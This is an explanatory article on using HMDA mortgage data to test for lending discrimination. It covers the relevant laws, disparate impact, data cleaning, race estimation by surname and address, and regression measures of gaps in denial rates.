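# Fair lending analysis with HMDA mortgage data: high-priced loan labels and disparate impact in machine-learning credit models

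## Mortgage records and the law against lending discrimination

Fair lending analysis tests whether a lender's decisions differ unlawfully by race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. For US mortgages, the main public evidence is the data on individual applications and loans that lenders report each year under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA). Regulators use the data to look for discrimination, journalists and community groups use it to publicize gaps in lending, and machine-learning researchers use it to train and audit credit models. Those models often predict whether a loan was "high-priced", meaning its yearly cost exceeded a market benchmark by a set margin.

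Several people and at least one computer program influence the outcome recorded in the file, so it helps to follow a single application first.

### One application, from submission to closing

Suppose a couple wants to buy a $350,000 house with a $280,000 loan. Their loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the loan as a share of the property's value, is 80 percent. They earn $7,500 a month and will owe $3,000 a month on all their debts, including the new mortgage, so their debt-to-income ratio (DTI) is 40 percent.

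The couple applies through a loan officer, who works for the lender, or through an independent broker. The officer collects proof of income, orders a credit report and suggests a type of loan, such as a conventional loan or one insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). If the credit report contains a blemish, the officer may or may not help the couple clear it up. That help can determine whether a borderline application succeeds, according to the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and four other federal agencies wrote for their examiners.

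The next step is underwriting, the decision whether to lend. The officer usually runs the file through an automated underwriting system, most often the software of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. These two government-sponsored companies buy mortgages from lenders, and their software assesses whether an application meets their standards. The lender does not have to follow the software's recommendation. A human underwriter checks the documents and the appraisal, and the lender may apply stricter rules. But a lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to approve one that no investor will buy, so investors have a large influence on the decision even though the lender formally makes it.

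Pricing also starts with the investor, who pays less for loans considered riskier, typically those with low credit scores or small down payments. The lender adds its margin and issues a rate sheet, from which the loan officer or broker quotes. Some lenders let their staff depart from the sheet, so FDIC examiners have to find out how much discretion over price and terms a lender leaves to managers, employees and independent brokers. Borrowers can also shop around, pay an upfront fee for a lower rate, or wait before locking in the rate.

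At closing, the couple signs and the lender pays out the money, then keeps the loan or sells it. Not every application gets that far. *The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act at Thirty-Five* (Fishbein and Essene, 2010) lists possible outcomes from the reporting rules, including a loan, an approval that the applicant turned down, a denial, a withdrawal and a file that the lender closed as incomplete.

### Why lenders report their mortgages

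HMDA requires most mortgage lenders to report the applications they receive and the loans they make or buy. Congress relied on publicity to influence lenders. As Fishbein and Essene note, the act restricts no lending practice and gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

That publicity was aimed at redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighborhoods because of who lived there or how old the houses were. In the early 1970s, community groups accused banks and savings institutions of taking deposits from older city neighborhoods and lending the money elsewhere. To prove it, they had to search county property records by hand, and critics could easily find flaws in the results. The chairman of the federal agency that supervised savings institutions admitted to a House subcommittee that the agency had the authority to demand the figures but had not used it. Congress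 then passed HMDA over the opposition of lenders and regulators, by 47 votes to 45 in the Senate and 177 to 147 in the House.

In the first HMDA reports, lenders published only their loan totals for each census tract, on paper, at a branch office. A reader could see that little money reached a neighborhood, but not who had applied or whom the lender had turned away.

Newspapers did much to change this. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reported that lending in white middle-income neighborhoods ran at five times the rate in comparable Black ones. The next year it obtained unpublished data from the savings regulator and found that savings institutions rejected Black applicants about twice as often as white applicants. Congress amended HMDA in 1988 and 1989. Lenders now had to report each application separately, with the applicant's race, sex and income, and the Federal Reserve, which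 then wrote the reporting rules, recognized a third purpose for the data. Alongside showing whether lenders served local housing needs and guiding public investment, HMDA would help to identify possible discrimination, as the CFPB's *Report on the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Rule Voluntary Review* (2023) recounts. (The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, took over the writing of HMDA rules in 2011.)

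HMDA data did not include loan prices at first, because for a long time the main concern was whether borrowers could get a loan at all. By the late 1990s, lenders were increasingly approving riskier borrowers and charging them more. The Federal Reserve revised the reporting rules in 2002. From 2004, according to the Woodstock Institute's *Fact Book Data Sources*, lenders had to report how far a loan's annual percentage rate (APR) exceeded the yield on comparable Treasury securities. The APR is a loan's yearly cost, including interest and most required fees. Lenders reported the gap only when it passed a threshold, so the data had no price information for cheaper loans.

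The data took their present form after the 2007 mortgage crisis. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required lenders to report more fields, and the CFPB's 2015 rule put the new requirements into effect, mostly from January 1, 2018. According to the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC, 2022), the statute called for more detail on loan terms and borrower demographics, and the CFPB used its discretion to add other fields, including the debt-to-income ratio (DTI). Lenders also began to report the interest rate, the property's value, the credit score and the automated underwriting system's recommendation. This was a big change for tests of discrimination, because lenders base their decisions on several of these facts.

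The CFPB estimated that HMDA records covered 93 to 97 percent of new first-lien mortgages between 2015 and 2019, excluding open-ended credit lines. The CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* counts about 4,768 lenders in the 2025 file, which anyone can download. To protect borrowers' privacy, the public version omits some of the data lenders report, including credit scores, and makes other data less precise.

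### The two statutes

Two other laws prohibit discrimination in mortgage lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in every kind of credit. Congress passed it in 1974 mainly to protect women, whom lenders routinely refused credit in their own names, and extended it to race and other characteristics in 1976. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of housing. Both laws cover mortgages, so a mortgage lender may not discriminate on any characteristic that either law protects. The table lists these characteristics, taken from the FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025).

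| | ECOA | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | All credit, including business loans | Housing, including home loans |
| Protected characteristics in both laws | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex |
| Protected characteristics in one law only | Marital status, age, income from public assistance, good-faith use of consumer credit rights | Disability, familial status (chiefly, having children under 18) |
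| Main public enforcers | CFPB, bank regulators, Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Justice Department |
| Private lawsuits | Yes | Yes |

Both laws name characteristics, such as race, rather than particular groups, so a white applicant rejected for being white has a claim, just as a Black applicant rejected for being Black would. An analyst still has to compare two groups, usually called the *protected group*, which may be at a disadvantage, and the *control group*, which serves as the baseline.

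### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A lender commits disparate treatment when it treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. Lenders sometimes say so openly, but more often the evidence comes from comparing similar files. For example, two couples might apply for the same mortgage, each with a credit report that still lists a court judgment that a court has since canceled. The loan officer asks the white couple about the judgment, learns of the mistake and approves the loan, but denies the Black couple's application without asking. The FDIC manual gives a similar example involving a car loan. Under the manual's definition, unequal treatment is enough if the lender has no credible, legitimate explanation for it. Nobody has to show that the officer was prejudiced or consciously meant to discriminate.

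A lender's policy can have a disparate impact even if it is neutral on its face and applied to everyone alike. The FDIC manual gives the example of a lender that has made no home loan below $60,000 for ten years. This rule shuts out buyers in neighborhoods with cheap houses, and it has a disparate impact if those buyers are disproportionately members of minority groups. The lender may be able to defend the rule, for instance because small loans cost nearly as much to process as large ones. The manual lists cost and profitability as possible justifications, but they must be real and not speculative. Even a justified rule can be illegal if another policy would serve the same purpose with less harm to the affected group.

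In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact, which the old text called the "effects test", from Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA. The change took effect on July 21, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports one of the lawsuits against it. Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

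### What a credit model is

A machine-learning credit model is a formula that a computer fits to past loans and a lender then applies to new applicants. It has *inputs*, the facts about an application, such as income, DTI and LTV. It has a *target*, the outcome that it learns to predict. A common target is default within some period, coded 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. During training, the computer adjusts the formula until its output matches the known outcomes of the past loans as closely as possible. For a new applicant with inputs $x$, the output is a *score*,

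$$s(x) \approx P(\text{target} = 1 \mid x),$$

an estimate of the probability that the outcome will occur.

A lender turns default scores into decisions by choosing a *cutoff* and denying applicants who score above it. Suppose the couple with the $280,000 loan gets a score of 0.06. The lender will approve them if the cutoff is 0.10 but deny them if it is 0.05. The share of each group that a lender denies therefore depends on the cutoff as well as the model, so a fairness figure for a model means little unless the cutoff is reported with it.

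Credit models can produce both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A model that takes race as an input and lowers applicants' scores because of it produces disparate treatment. If the developer leaves race out, two applicants with identical inputs get identical scores, which removes that problem unless somebody deliberately chose another input as a stand-in for race. Disparate impact remains possible because income, debt and property values differ on average between racial groups. These problems did not begin with machine learning, and the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* (2009) already had a part on disparate impact and credit scoring algorithms.

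### Why a gap in outcomes is not yet a violation

Suppose a lender denies 20 percent of its Black applicants and 10 percent of its white applicants. That is the same two-to-one ratio that the Atlanta newspaper found, and it is certainly worth asking about. But it could come about in the following way. The lender denies 30 percent of applicants whose DTI is above 45 percent and 5 percent of everyone else, at the same rates for both races. Among its Black applicants 60 percent have a DTI above 45; among its white applicants 20 percent do. Then the denial rates are

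$$\text{Black: } 0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 20\%$$

$$\text{white: } 0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 10\%$$

Differences in debt account for the whole gap, and within each debt bracket the lender treats both groups alike, so these figures are not evidence of disparate treatment. They don't rule out disparate impact, because the lender's way of weighing debt is a neutral policy with an unequal effect and may not be justified.

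Equal denial rates can also mislead. Suppose the white applicants are the same as before, but every Black applicant has a DTI of 45 percent or less and the lender denies 10 percent of them. Both groups now have an overall denial rate of 10 percent, but among applicants with a DTI of 45 percent or less, the lender denies Black applicants twice as often as white applicants.

The FDIC manual states that a disparity "is not alone proof of a violation". Fishbein and Essene compare HMDA to a thermometer, since a high reading is a reason to look for the cause but doesn't identify it. Early redlining studies had the same limit. They showed that few loans went to minority neighborhoods, but critics replied that the studies had not measured how many residents had wanted loans. Application-level records addressed part of that objection, and the fields that lenders began to collect in 2018 address more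 of it. Analysts can now use the public file to compare applicants with similar debt, income and property values, but they still need the lender's own files or the regulators' version of the data to compare applicants with similar credit scores.

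## Preparing HMDA records for a fair lending test

A HMDA file is a table with one row for each application or loan. The rows cover home purchases, refinancings, credit lines, apartment buildings and loans that one lender bought from another. Before testing for discrimination, an analyst has to narrow the file to applications that a lender could reasonably have treated alike. Each choice about which records to keep can change the measured gap between groups, sometimes by a lot.

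### Choosing a file

Lenders submit their records for each calendar year by March 1 of the next year. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of federal financial regulators, helps publish the data in several versions, and the later versions contain more of the lenders' corrections.

| File | Point at which the data freeze | Latest year, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
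| Modified register | The March 1 submissions, published by March 31 | 2025 |
| Snapshot | A fixed date in late spring | 2025 |
| One-year dataset | After about another year of corrections | 2024 |
| Three-year dataset | December 31 of the third year after the loans | 2022 |

The modified register is released first but has fewer columns. It lacks the census figures on each neighborhood and the "derived" columns, which reduce each application's many race and ethnicity entries to one category (Buresch 2025, *Understanding HMDA Data Releases*). The agencies also publish a dynamic file, which they update weekly, according to the credit union regulator NCUA. Two people who download it a month apart may get different rows, so it is a poor basis for a result that someone else will need to check.

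For most tests, the latest frozen version of each year's data is best. A study of 2022 through 2025 would use the three-year dataset for 2022, the one-year datasets for 2023 and 2024, and the snapshot for 2025. The online Data Browser automatically uses the latest frozen version too, according to the FFIEC's *Static Datasets*.

The 2025 snapshot covers 4,782 institutions as of June 1, 2026. The FFIEC announced it without a record count, but the total is probably close to that of the spring register, which had more than 13.5 million records according to American Banker's *Rocket leads UWM in 2025 HMDA loan count, trails in volume*. RiskExec, a compliance software company, compared the two files in *Reading the Latest HMDA Peer Snapshot Data With Care* (2026). It found 12 lenders that were only in the snapshot and another 44 whose record counts differed, by more than 215,000 records in total.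 Anyone who downloads the snapshot can count its rows, and should note the total along with the file's name and date.

### Which lenders report

The records are least complete for small and rural lenders, some of which don't appear in any of these files. According to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Chart of the Week*, a lender reports only if, in each of the two preceding years, it made at least 25 closed-end loans (ordinary mortgages for a fixed amount) or opened at least 200 open-end credit lines. The rule itself, in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), adds conditions such as having an office in a metropolitan area. Small banks and credit unions are also exempt. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Adjusts HMDA Asset Exemption Threshold* (2026) gives the asset limit as $58 million for 2025 data and $59 million for 2026 data.

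Older guides can give outdated reporting thresholds. The CFPB's *A Beginner’s Guide to Accessing and Using Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Data* (2022) lists the closed-end threshold as 100 loans. That was correct in June 2022, but a federal court struck it down that September, and the threshold returned to 25. The number of reporting institutions then rose from 4,460 in the 2022 data to 5,113 in the 2023 data, according to an official release on Publicnow. A change in lending between those two years may partly reflect new lenders in the file.

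Since 2018, many small banks and credit unions that report HMDA data have been allowed to leave out some fields, including DTI, LTV and rate spread. The public file marks these gaps "Exempt" or 1111, and statistical software will treat 1111 as an ordinary number unless the analyst recodes it. The 2023 snapshot had about 266,000 partially exempt records that did not indicate whether the loan was closed-end or open-end. Deleting partially exempt records removes many small community lenders from the test.

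An executive order of March 13, 2026 may eventually shrink the HMDA data. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), tells the CFPB to consider raising the asset threshold for smaller banks (defined as those with under $100 billion in assets), excluding inquiries from HMDA, and revising disclosures to protect privacy and reduce burdens on lenders. But the National Law Review's *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Revisit Mortgage Rules* (2026) notes that the order "does not itself change existing law". The CFPB has since asked for public comments under the order by August 10, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Requests Information on Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*. That request covers closing disclosures, reverse mortgages and the right to cancel a loan, but not HMDA, according to WBK's *CFPB Issues RFI Aiming to Reduce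 Regulatory Burdens*.

In February 2026, the CFPB published a notice on extending the existing HMDA collection. Inside Mortgage Finance reported in March that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had ended a separate collection of fair housing loan data, but that decision left HMDA reporting in place.

### Fields and filters

Lenders report up to 110 data points for each application, but a fair lending test needs relatively few of them. The table follows the field list in the FFIEC's *Public HMDA*.

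| Field | What the public file shows | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | A code from 1 to 8 | Some codes involve no decision by the lender |
| Race, ethnicity, sex | Separate entries for applicant and co-applicant, plus derived categories | "White" includes Hispanic white applicants |
| Income | Gross annual income, in thousands of dollars | The amount the lender relied on, which may not be all the applicant's income |
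| DTI | Whole percentages from 36 to 49, and ranges outside them | Numbers and text share a column |
| LTV | All debt secured by the property, as a share of its value | Includes second mortgages |
| Loan amount, property value | Midpoint of a $10,000 interval | Too coarse for calculating LTV |
| Loan type | Conventional, FHA, Veterans Affairs or Agriculture Department | Each has its own underwriting rules |
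| Lien status | First or subordinate | Second mortgages usually cost more |
| Rate spread | APR minus a benchmark rate | Denied applications have none |
| Denial reason | Up to four reasons from a list of nine | Exists only for denials |

Analysts use other fields to filter the records, often starting with first-lien, closed-end loans on site-built homes that have one to four units and that the borrower plans to live in. They usually remove reverse mortgages and business loans. They also test purchases separately from refinancings, and conventional loans separately from FHA loans, because the underwriting standards differ.

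Filtering can also hide steering. If loan officers direct Black applicants who qualify for conventional loans toward FHA loans, a test within each loan type will not detect it. It helps to tabulate which products each group applied for before splitting the sample.

### Reading the action codes

| Code | Outcome | Denial test | Price test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lender made the loan | Yes, as an approval | Yes |
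| 2 | Lender approved, applicant turned it down | Yes, as an approval | No |
| 3 | Lender denied the application | Yes, as a denial | No |
| 4 | Applicant withdrew | No, test separately | No |
| 5 | Lender closed the file as incomplete | No, test separately | No |
| 6 | Lender bought the loan from another lender | No | No |
| 7 | Lender denied a preapproval request | No, test separately | No |
| 8 | Lender granted a preapproval, applicant did not use it | No, test separately | No |

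The usual denial rate is the number of code 3 records divided by the number of records with codes 1, 2 and 3. Code 2 counts as an approval because the lender approved the application. Code 2 records don't belong in the main price test, since nobody paid the offered price.

A lender that reports a purchased loan (code 6) did not decide on the original application. The lender that did may have reported the same loan under code 1, so keeping both records would count the loan twice. Buyers also often leave out the borrower's race, which the rules allow. Preapprovals need their own test because only some lenders have a preapproval program, and including denied preapprovals (code 7) in the main test would give those lenders extra denials.

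Withdrawn and incomplete applications are harder to deal with. Suppose a lender gets 100 applications from each of two groups:

- From Black applicants, it approves 48 and denies 12, and 40 end as withdrawn or incomplete.
- From white applicants, it approves 81 and denies 9, and 10 end as withdrawn or incomplete.

Among the applications the lender decided, the denial rates are 20 and 10 percent. With all 100 applications in the denominator, they are 12 and 9 percent, and most of the gap disappears. The first calculation is the better measure of denials, but it leaves out the large difference in unfinished applications. Black applicants may have dropped out because they found better offers elsewhere, or because loan officers gave them less help with their paperwork. The codes don't show which explanation is right, so it is worth testing the gap in unfinished applications separately and reviewing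 the files.

### What the public file leaves out

The CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019) lists what the agency removes from the records before publication:

- credit scores
- the automated underwriting system's recommendation
- the dates of the application and the decision
- the property's address, though not its census tract
- the loan number and the loan officer's identification number
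- free-text answers, including those about race and reasons for denial

The CFPB also rounds or groups other values. It publishes loan amounts and property values as the midpoint of each $10,000 interval, so the couple with the $280,000 loan on a $350,000 house would appear with a $285,000 loan on a $355,000 house. Their DTI of 40 percent would appear unchanged, but a DTI of 33 percent would appear as "30%-<36%". Ages also appear as ranges.

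The rounding matters a lot for cheap houses. A $71,000 loan on a $79,000 house has an LTV of 90 percent, but the public file rounds both amounts to $75,000, which gives an LTV of 100 percent. The CFPB does not round the published LTV field, so analysts should use it where the lender reported it. It is also safer to treat DTI as a set of categories. Converting the whole column to numbers usually turns every text range into a missing value, which leaves only applicants with DTIs between 36 and 49 percent.

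Public HMDA data do not include applicants' credit scores. Lenders began collecting scores for HMDA in 2018 and reporting them in 2019, but the CFPB withholds them. The common but mistaken claim that scores have been public since 2018 may come from a public column called "applicant_credit_score_type", which gives the brand of scoring model the lender used. For example, a 3 in that column means "FICO Risk Score Classic 04" and tells you nothing about the applicant's credit. A study that controls for individual credit scores must have taken them from another source.

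Regulators receive the records as lenders reported them, including credit scores, exact debt ratios, dates and the underwriting software's recommendations. Unlike outsiders, they can find two applicants with the same score who applied to the same loan officer in the same week, then ask the lender for both files.

### Race, couples and missing answers

The file lists up to five races each for the applicant and co-applicant, and the derived race column reduces them to one category. If one applicant is white and the other belongs to a minority group, the category is "Joint", so a comparison of "Black or African American" with "White" leaves out every application with one Black and one white applicant.

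An analyst can instead classify each application by the first applicant, or count it as Black if either person is Black. None of these rules is clearly right. Joint applications often have two incomes and may be stronger, so the choice of rule can affect the gap. The analyst should pick a rule before looking at the results and then check whether another rule changes them. Ethnicity is a separate question on the form, so an analyst has to combine the race and ethnicity columns to get a control group of non-Hispanic white applicants.

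Many applications don't list the applicant's race, since applicants may decline to answer. If they decline in person, the lender must record race and ethnicity based on appearance or surname, and another column shows whether it did so. Lenders don't have to do this for applications by mail, telephone or internet, so missing answers are probably more common at lenders that work mainly online.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose a lender denied 200 of 1,000 Black applicants and 100 of 1,000 white applicants, a gap of 10 percentage points. It also denied 60 of 200 applicants whose race is unknown. Assume that these 200 are all either Black or white. The gap is largest if the 60 denied applicants were all Black and the other 140 all white:

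$$\frac{260}{1{,}060} - \frac{100}{1{,}140} \approx 16 \text{ points}$$

It is smallest if the 60 were all white and the 140 all Black:

$$\frac{200}{1{,}140} - \frac{160}{1{,}060} \approx 2 \text{ points}$$

Neither extreme is likely. But the range is wide, even though race is missing for only one applicant in eleven.

### Estimating race from surname and address

Another approach is to estimate the missing race. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods. Its main use in fair lending is for car loans and other credit where the law generally forbids lenders to ask about race. For an applicant with surname $s$ who lives in census tract $g$, Bayes' rule gives

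$$P(\text{Black} \mid s, g) = \frac{P(\text{Black} \mid s)\,P(g \mid \text{Black})}{\sum_r P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}$$

where $r$ runs over all the racial groups. Suppose, to keep things short, that there are only two groups. Nationwide, 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. The applicant's tract is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 of every 100,000 white people. Then

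$$P(\text{Black} \mid s, g) = \frac{0.4 \times 6}{0.4 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 1} = 0.80$$

The address raises the estimate from 40 to 80 percent. In a tract that is home to 1 of every 100,000 Black people and 3 of every 100,000 white people, the estimate for the same surname would be 18 percent.

The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. It also relies on figures for all residents, although mortgage applicants may be a different mix. Some people also change their surname when they marry. The method tends to be more accurate for Hispanic and Asian applicants, many of whom have distinctive surnames, than for Black applicants, who share many surnames with white people.

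Even accurate race probabilities can give a wrong estimate of the gap in denial rates. Some analysts count an applicant as Black only if the probability is at least 80 percent. This rule mostly picks out Black applicants in heavily Black neighborhoods and misses those in mixed ones. If the applicants it picks out have lower incomes on average than those it misses, the lender will probably deny a larger share of them, and the test will overstate the denial rate for Black applicants as a whole.

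Using the probabilities as weights avoids the cutoff but can cause the opposite error. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 80 percent probability of being Black, and 80 of them are Black and 20 are white. The lender denies 16 of the Black applicants (20 percent) and 2 of the white applicants (10 percent). The analyst sees only 18 denials among 100 people with identical probabilities, so the weighted denial rate is 18 percent for both groups and does not show the real 10-point gap. Weighting can detect gaps only between people with different names or neighborhoods.

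Outsiders cannot run BISG on HMDA data because the records contain no names. The records also give the census tract of the property, which for a home purchase is usually not where the applicant lived when applying. Lenders and examiners can use the method because they have the loan files.

### How deleting incomplete rows changes the gap

Deleting rows with missing values, as many analysts routinely do, can ruin a fair lending test on HMDA data. Denied applications have no rate spread, so a command that deletes every row with an empty cell will delete every denial. Deleting only the rows with missing values in the columns that the test uses is better, but it can still distort the result.

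This example uses the same lender but leaves out the applicants of unknown race. Suppose the lender rejects some people for bad credit before it calculates their DTI. DTI is then missing for 100 of the 200 denied Black applicants and 20 of the 100 denied white applicants. Every approved application has a DTI.

| | Black applicants denied | White applicants denied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 10.0 points |
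| Rows with a DTI | 100 of 900 (11.1%) | 80 of 980 (8.2%) | 2.9 points |

Deleting 120 of 2,000 rows removed more than two-thirds of the gap. Deletion can also inflate the gap. If DTI were missing only for 50 of the denied white applicants, the gap would grow to 14.7 points.

The common remedy of keeping the rows and making "DTI missing" its own category doesn't help here, because the value is missing as a result of the decision the analyst is trying to test. The lender denied everyone in that category, so Black and white applicants within it have the same denial rate, and the gap among everyone else is still only 2.9 points.

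Before deleting any records, an analyst should count the missing values by race and by outcome. If they are concentrated among denials, the analyst can run the test both with and without the debt-to-income ratio (DTI) and publish both results. A lender or regulator can often do better by checking the loan files, which may list the applicant's debts even if nobody calculated the ratio.

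## Testing whether applicants were denied unequally

After cleaning the records, an analyst can start with raw denial rates, then compare applicants with similar finances, then fit a regression that adjusts for many characteristics at once, and finally read individual loan files. Each step takes more work but rules out more innocent explanations for a gap in denial rates.

### Raw denial rates

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* by Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) uses the regulators' version of the HMDA data and reports that lenders denied 18 percent of Black mortgage applicants and 8 percent of white applicants in 2018 and 2019. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* by Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026) reports rates of 38.6 and 20.9 percent for the Chicago area in 2023. The two sets of rates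 are not directly comparable because the national data cover only 30-year, fixed-rate first mortgages whose applications had gone through automated underwriting, while the Chicago data have no such limits. Lenders are much more likely to deny applications that have not gone through automated underwriting.

*A Stagnant Mortgage Market* (Richardson, 2026), a report for NCRC, gives a national denial rate of about 7 percent for home purchases in 2025. Lenders cited debt-to-income ratio in 42 percent of those denials, up from 35 percent in 2021. The report gives no denial rates by race, which NCRC left to later parts of the series, but anyone can calculate them from the 2025 snapshot by applying the filters and the denial formula to each group.

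A raw gap may also be due to chance, especially at a small lender. The standard check divides the gap by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_B - p_W}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B} + \dfrac{p_W(1-p_W)}{n_W}}}$$

Here $p_B$ and $p_W$ are the two denial rates, and $n_B$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of applicants. If a lender denies 20 percent of 1,000 Black applicants and 10 percent of 1,000 white applicants, $z$ is 6.3. Chance alone produces a $z$ above 2 or below −2 only about one time in 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap. With the same rates but 50 applicants in each group, $z$ is 1.4, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

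### Comparing similar applicants

The simplest way to adjust for finances is to pair each Black applicant with a similar white one. *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (Ghoba and Colaner, 2021) does this with about 3.2 million home purchase applications from 2019. Before matching, lenders approved 89.8 percent of the white applications and 76.7 percent of the Black ones. Ghoba and Colaner sorted income, DTI and LTV into brackets. For each Black application, they looked for a white one in the same brackets, with the same loan type and several other shared features. They found a match for 339,849 of the 362,652 Black applications. A smaller gap in approvals remained after matching.

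Ghoba and Colaner go too far in attributing the remaining gap to race alone. They had no credit scores, and one of their income brackets runs from $53,000 to $107,000, so a matched pair can include one applicant who earns twice as much as the other.

Rathod and colleagues used broader groups, sorting almost 100,000 Chicago applications into five clusters by income, loan amount, DTI and LTV. In one cluster, lenders denied 44.8 percent of Black applicants and 20.3 percent of white applicants. The gap is large, but five clusters are too few to group only similar applications together. This cluster had an average loan of $116,000 and an average LTV of 43 percent, so it probably mixes refinancings and home equity loans with purchases.

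The same authors also searched the records for association rules, which are patterns of the form "applications with feature A tend to end in denial". The strongest rule linked a high DTI to denial. High-DTI applications that ended in denial made up 10.7 percent of all applications (the rule's *support*). The denial rate among high-DTI applications was 67.2 percent (its *confidence*), which is 2.81 times the overall denial rate (its *lift*).

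The search found no rule involving race, but its settings made that almost inevitable. The authors kept only rules with at least 10 percent support and 50 percent confidence. Black applicants made up 15.6 percent of the file and lenders denied 38.6 percent of them, so denied Black applicants were only about 6 percent of the file. As the authors acknowledge, no rule linking Black applicants to denial could reach 10 percent support. The rule "Black applicants tend to be denied" would also fail the confidence test, at 38.6 percent. Searches like this find the most common patterns among denials, so they are a poor way to test whether lenders treat a minority group differently.

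### Estimating the gap with a regression

Matching gets difficult as the list of characteristics grows, because fewer and fewer applicants agree on all of them. A regression estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Black}_i + \gamma_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \gamma_k x_{ik}$$

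Here $p_i$ is the probability that the lender denies application $i$, $\text{Black}_i$ is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and the $x$ terms are controls such as DTI, LTV and income. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the *odds* of denial. A 20 percent chance of denial means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The number of interest is the *odds ratio* $e^\beta$, the odds for a Black applicant divided by the odds for a white applicant with the same controls.

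Suppose a regression on one lender's applications gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.94 + 0.59\,\text{Black} + 2.10\,\text{HighDTI}$$

where HighDTI is 1 if the DTI is above 45 percent. The odds ratio for race is $e^{0.59}$, or 1.8. Converting the odds back to probabilities gives these denial rates:

| | White | Black | Difference | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTI of 45 or less | 5.0% | 8.7% | 3.7 points | 1.7 |
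| DTI above 45 | 30.2% | 43.8% | 13.6 points | 1.5 |

The odds ratio is 1.8 in both rows, but a Black applicant is not 1.8 times as likely to be denied in either row. The difference in percentage points depends heavily on how risky the applicant looks. To get a single figure, the analyst can predict each Black applicant's probability of denial twice, once with Black set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and average the differences. If 60 percent of the Black applicants have a high DTI, the average is 9.7 points. Some analysts instead fit an ordinary linear regression to an outcome coded 0 or 1, so that the race coefficient is itself a difference in probability.

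People often confuse odds ratios with ratios of denial rates. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes a logistic regression that the news organization The Markup ran on 2,433,071 applications for conventional home purchase loans from 2019. The regression had 17 variables, including debt-to-income ratio (DTI) and loan-to-value ratio (LTV). The Markup reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as similar white applicants, 1.7 times for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. These are odds ratios, so the true ratios of denial rates are somewhat lower. The Markup also reported that applicants with a DTI of 50 percent or more were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with a healthy DTI. Taken literally, that is possible only if lenders denied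 fewer than 2.2 percent of the healthy group, because a denial rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

The Markup also ran the regression for 72 large lenders and 959 local areas. It found a significant racial gap at 26 lenders. In 89 areas, at least one group had an odds ratio of 1.5 or more. Most of the other areas had too few applications for a meaningful result, so the count of 89 does not measure how widespread the gaps are.

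### When the credit score is missing

Lenders objected that The Markup's analysis lacked credit scores. In its *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association also complained that the analysis left out FHA loans, which serve borrowers with low scores and small down payments. The second complaint is weaker because analysts routinely test conventional loans separately, and Martinez notes that Black applicants obtained FHA loans about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for white applicants.

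The objection about credit scores is serious. If a regression leaves out something that affects denials and also differs by race, the race coefficient picks up part of its effect. In a linear regression, the estimated gap is

$$\beta_{\text{estimated}} = \beta_{\text{true}} + \gamma\,\delta$$

where $\gamma$ is the effect of one credit score point on the probability of denial, and $\delta$ is the average difference in scores between Black and white applicants who are alike on the other controls. Suppose each extra point lowers the probability of denial by 0.1 percentage points, and Black applicants' scores are 40 points lower. Then $\gamma\delta$ is $(-0.1)\times(-40)$, or 4 points. A lender that ignores race completely will appear to have a 4-point gap, and a lender with a true gap of 2 points will appear to have one of 6.

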